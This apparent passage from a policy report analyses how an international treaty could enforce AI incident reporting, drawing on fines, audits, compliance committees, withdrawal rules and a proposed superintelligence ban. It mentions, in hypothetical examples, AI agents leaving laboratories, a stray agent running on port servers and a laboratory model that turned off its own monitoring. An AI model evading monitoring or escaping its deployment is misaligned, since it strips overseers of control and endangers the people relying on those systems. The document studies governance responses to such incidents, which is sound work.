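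Other governments also watch for violations. Scher and colleagues borrow from arms control a promise not to interfere with "national technical means", the satellites and electronic surveillance that states use to check on one another. They add an office to collect what each party finds. Satellites can help with audits by showing that a data centre gives off more heat than its declared work would explain, but they cannot show an AI agent leaving a laboratory. An intelligence service that detects an intrusion by listening in on foreign networks will hesitate to reveal how it knows. The secretariat's right to question a party helps because asking a question discloses less than making an accusation.

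The easiest check may be to compare the reports that different regulators receive. A developer based in State X that sells in the EU may have to report an incident to both X and the EU. If the EU's AI Office holds a report and the secretariat has no notice from X, either X judged the incident to be below the reporting threshold or it chose not to notify the secretariat. The AI Act's confidentiality rules make it hard to pass on the reports, but a company could use the same reference number for an incident in every jurisdiction, and each regulator could send the secretariat only its list of numbers.

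Comparing the lists also gives an estimate of how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose the parties send 40 notices in a year, the secretariat learns of 30 incidents from victims, whistleblowers and the press, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Governments therefore reported 40% of the incidents that the secretariat found by other means. If that rate holds generally, there were about 100 incidents in total, and 42 of them appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but highly visible incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably above 100 and the reporting rate below 40%.

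### Fines on companies

National fines are the lightest measure because a domestic regulator or attorney general can bring the case without an international decision. The table shows the current maximum fines for a hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Maximum for failing to report | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
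| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 13 minutes' revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 13 or 39 minutes' revenue |

New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to a tenth of those amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that the governor had wanted a flat $1 million. The penalties in New York and California apply only to large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have to report. In New York, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report or a false statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts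 the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, so a hospital harmed by a developer's failure to report cannot sue under the act.

Whether these fines would deter concealment depends partly on the chance of discovery. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost customers and lawsuits. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out and the company pays the $20 million plus the fine. Silence is cheaper unless the fine exceeds $180 million, because 10% of $200 million is $20 million. The European maximum is high enough, but New York's $3 million would deter this company only if the chance of discovery were above 87%. Better detection lowers the fine needed, to just over $20 million if the chance of discovery is 50%.

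Data protection law offers a precedent for fining companies that report incidents late. In 2020 the Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it poorly. But fining companies does little to make governments comply. It cannot make up for a faulty statute like State X's, and a government that wants an incident kept secret will not fine the company for hiding it.

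### Public scores

The aviation body ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors ask each government several hundred standard questions about its laws, inspectors and accident investigations, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers. The worldwide average has been a little under 70% in recent years. When auditors find a serious danger that the government has not corrected, ICAO also publishes a warning about the country.

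Thailand received such a warning in June 2015. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, the United States lowered its own rating of the country that December, and Thailand rebuilt its regulator. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Publicity worked because other governments acted on it and Thai airlines stood to lose flights.

A reviewer of AI reporting could score each party on its reporting statute, its reporting form, its answers to test messages, and its usual delay between learning of an incident and sending notice. The secretariat should publish each result separately, because an average could hide a party's failure to answer test messages. The scores measure whether a reporting system exists, so a government with an excellent system could still decide not to use it.

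### A committee for states that fall short

Under the Montreal Protocol, an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, handles cases of non-compliance. Another party, the secretariat or the non-compliant state itself can bring a case. The committee looks for an amicable solution and reports to the meeting of all parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend privileges.

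In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop producing chlorofluorocarbons by the 1996 deadline. They agreed to support a later date and foreign funding for closing the factories, but restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions, but ended production in 2000. Giving money and time to a state that admits it cannot comply is a good model for dealing with a ministry that has no staff to run a contact point.

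Global Observatory's *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025) recommends a similar committee, together with regular national reports and majority voting, whatever the treaty's initial duties. It also advises negotiators to write the details into the treaty, because leaving them to a later conference invites delay. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* observes that the Paris Agreement and several other newer treaties omit the enforcement elements of the Montreal procedure, and that people generally regard such committees as the softer alternative to a court.

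The procedure suits states that want to comply but cannot. A government that hides incidents will not refer itself to the committee, and because the committee meets only a few times a year, it cannot help while an AI agent is still running.

### Loss of privileges

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, enforces a reporting duty very similar to the one at issue here. If a country fails to file its annual trade report for three years in a row without a good excuse, the treaty's standing committee can recommend that other parties stop trading listed species with it. The country can usually end the suspension just by sending the missing reports.

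In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office. The vote came four years after the chemical attacks that prompted it, and Syria's government gave no sign of changing course.

An AI treaty could suspend a non-compliant party's vote, its committee seats and, most importantly, the recognition of its audits. Developers would press their governments to regain that recognition, as airlines press theirs to secure the Cape Town discount. The treaty should not withhold warnings as a penalty, since that would punish the public. These penalties work only if a country values what it stands to lose. A state without developers loses little if its audits are no longer recognized, and one with a very large home market may not mind.

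### Conditions on market access

The measures so far apply only to parties, but shipping conventions also affect ships from countries that never joined. Under the safety and pollution conventions, a port state may inspect foreign ships and detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. Ships from non-parties must receive "no more favourable treatment". European port authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982. They publish each flag's detention record, inspect ships from poorly performing flags more often, and ban ships they have detained repeatedly. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a country outside the conventions.

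Parties to an AI treaty could ban the sale of a model in their markets unless its developer, wherever it was based, accepted the audit and reporting rules. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Such a rule would give non-member states less reason to stay out, since their companies would have to follow the treaty's rules anyway to sell in member states.

Countries can enforce rules on ships when they enter port, but controlling market access doesn't reach models that companies use only internally or open weights that anyone can download. Trade law is another difficulty. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles the way it did. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998 because Washington applied it rigidly and unequally, but they accepted a more flexible version in 2001. A market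 condition for AI would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if foreign developers could meet it by following equivalent rules in their own country. Even a lawful condition can provoke retaliation, and developers may choose not to release a model in a small market that imposes one.

### Courts that a quarter of the parties declined

Under Article 11 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, parties to a dispute must first consult. If they have not settled it after a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state may declare when it joins that it does not accept arbitration, referral to the Court, or both.

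The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists declarations by 37 parties that have used this right, most recently Uzbekistan in May 2025. Iraq's declaration is narrower than the others and rejects only arbitrators appointed from outside. North Korea also made a declaration but never ratified the convention. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties, so 28% of the states have opted out.

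Each declaration also releases the other parties from the procedure in their dealings with that state. Compulsory settlement therefore applies fully only among the remaining 95 states, which form 4,465 of the 8,646 possible pairs (52%). Opt-outs are most common among the states where accidents are most likely to start. Of the 31 states that the Nuclear Energy Agency lists as operating a nuclear power plant, 14 have opted out (45%), compared with 23 of the 101 others (23%). The 14 include the United States, France, China and Russia, which have the most reactors.

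Every party to the nuclear convention has the same duty to warn, but a neighbour can take only some of them to court for breaking it. An AI treaty with the same clause would probably leave the states that host frontier developers outside the court's jurisdiction. Drafters could put dispute settlement in the core and accept that some states would not join. They could also limit what a tribunal may decide, since a government that would never let judges review its AI policy might let a panel rule within thirty days on whether a notice was late. Without a limited procedure like this, the year of consultation required before a case makes a court useless during an emergency, and a judgment mainly settles blame and compensation.

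### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, after finding that the country had concealed nuclear work, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also bring serious cases to the Council.

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution, as Russia and China did in 2017 to block sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could never act against the two countries whose companies matter most. How well sanctions work is also uncertain. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 37 studies because almost four decades of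 research had produced no consensus on what makes sanctions succeed. Referral to the Council is best kept for a state that shelters a runaway system and refuses all contact, because that would be a threat to peace as well as a reporting failure.

### Do treaties with penalties work better?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, led by the international lawyer Steven Hoffman. His team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

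Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, with or without enforcement, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not. It compares four design features: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement procedures. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Read literally, this supports the loss of privileges but not scores or committees without sanctions.

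The study shows an association that may not be causal, because states choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that ratification is not random, that the purpose behind a treaty may explain results credited to the treaty, and that the statistical corrections are highly imperfect. Governments may accept penalties mostly where they already intend to comply. The boundaries between the four features are also uncertain. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped "naming and shaming" with fines as a form of enforcement, but a published score could count as either naming and shaming or transparency.

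The result on transparency counts less against a reporting treaty. The treaties in the study used transparency to achieve something else, such as less pollution or less child labour. The parties to an incident treaty want the reports themselves, and it is much easier to observe whether those arrive.

Timing also mattered. Hoffman's team found much smaller effects in studies of the period after ratification, and none in studies of the period after a treaty's entry into force. Poirier suspects that the negotiations cause much of the effect by drawing attention and putting officials in touch with one another. He also reports larger effects for treaties negotiated among about five countries or fewer. If he is right, the talks between American and Chinese specialists about their incident channel could help even before anyone agrees on a penalty.

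### Clauses from a proposed ban

The draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 has the most complete enforcement chapter of any AI proposal. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, prohibits training above 10^24 operations, and sets out a multi-step procedure for suspected breaches.

A party with a concern notifies the other state and sends a copy to the treaty's Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed by the chemical weapons treaty. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can gather documents, hold closed technical sessions, or approve an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of an inspection's approval. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require a state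 to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states must try milder measures first, and a state that takes such action must publicly say what would make it stop.

The draft derives Protective Actions from the right of self-defence, on the premise that superintelligence could kill everyone. A reporting treaty does not support that inference, because a late notice is not an armed attack. A government that risked an air strike by admitting it had lost control of a system would also have a strong reason not to admit it. A reporting treaty should leave out surrender of hardware too, because it would also discourage governments from reporting.

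The question-and-answer procedure transfers well, but its deadlines need changing. Suppose State Y finds the stray agent on its port's servers and questions State X at 06:00 on Monday. X could acknowledge the message on Tuesday evening, explain itself early on Saturday, and meet both deadlines while the agent stayed on the servers for five days. When a system may still be running, the questioned state should have to supply the contents of a first notice within 24 hours. Five days is reasonable for explaining why it sent no notice.

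The United States and China are the Council's initial members in this draft, and an inspection needs consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-member Council that decides by majority. For a finding that a notice was late, a majority vote that excludes the accused state seems better.

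### Leaving under suspicion

A party that expects an adverse finding can also withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed older treaties on weapons and the environment. None included conditions for ending the whole treaty, but most had rules for a single state to leave. For an agreement that limits the size of training runs, Finke recommends a five-year term, a possible two-year extension, and withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

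That reason for a short notice period does not apply to warnings. Reporting an incident does not slow a developer down, so a rival's new data centre is no reason to stop. A short notice period would also let an accused state leave before anyone had ruled on its conduct. The nuclear convention requires a year's notice, as long as its consultation period. An AI treaty could do the same, and require a state, even after it leaves, to report every incident that began while it was a party and answer questions about it.

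### Punishing silence and protecting candour

Penalties meant to secure incident reports can deter them instead. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the United States and the EU had restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for its skill at genetic sequencing. No treaty had imposed a penalty, but the next health minister to find a new variant will remember the restrictions. Finke considers relaxing limits on AI if there have been few incidents, and worries that somebody might stage incidents to keep the limits in place. The temptation to hide incidents seems just as strong, since a government that wants higher limits would gain from each one it didn't report.

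The opposing argument is that states ignore duties when neglecting them has no consequences. Finke cites the Paris Agreement on climate change. New national plans were due in February 2025, and by September only 57 of the 194 parties had filed one. More than a hundred had done so by the climate conference that November, so much of the failure was lateness rather than refusal. States have also been late to notify under the Health Regulations, which have no penalties either. Unlike a climate plan, a warning about a running agent is not useful if it arrives nine months late.

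These arguments are compatible because they concern different penalties, those for the incident and those for concealing it. In the earlier example, the fine for concealment had to exceed $180 million. Suppose the regulator would also fine the company $30 million for the incident it reported. Reporting would then cost the company $50 million, and the fine for concealment would have to exceed $450 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. At a 10% chance of discovery, each extra dollar in fines for the incident requires nine more in fines for concealing it. The cheapest way to get reports is therefore to reduce what a prompt report costs the company and keep the heavy penalties for concealment.

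In 2001, a new Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own errors and made failure to report an offence. Reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year under the law. The increase shows how much controllers had left unreported, though it doesn't separate the effect of the protection from that of the duty to report.

Uber hid a 2016 data breach that affected 57 million people and paid the hackers to keep quiet. It later paid American states $148 million in a settlement whose size owed much to the cover-up, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing investigators and concealing a crime. In competition law, the European Commission excuses the first member of a cartel to come forward from its fine. A similar rule for AI incidents could speed up reporting. A shipping company and the developer of its AI agent often both know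 about an incident, and each would hurry to report it if only the first to do so received full protection.

| What happened | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within the deadline | No fine based on the notice; victims can still sue on other evidence | No measure |
| Late notice, before anyone asked | A modest fine that grows each day | Explains itself to the committee, which can offer help |
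| Notice only after a question or a leak | A fine set as a share of revenue | A public finding, and no recognition of its audits until it corrects the fault |
| False denial or destroyed records | The maximum fine, and prosecution of those responsible | Loss of its vote, market conditions, and a tribunal or the Security Council |

The scheme depends on distinguishing concealment from honest mistakes. When State Z's laboratory model turned off its monitoring, officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether to notify. If the treaty treated every wrong judgement as concealment, ministries would report everything, and important warnings would be harder to find.

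One solution is to make each contact point keep a sealed log of the incidents it decided not to notify, with the date, the facts it knew and its reasons. The secretariat would open an entry only if the incident later came to light some other way. It would treat the failure to notify as a mistake if the entry gave plausible reasons, and as concealment if there was no entry. A government could still fill its log with excuses, but an official would have to write and sign each false reason, and that official could later use the whistleblower channel.
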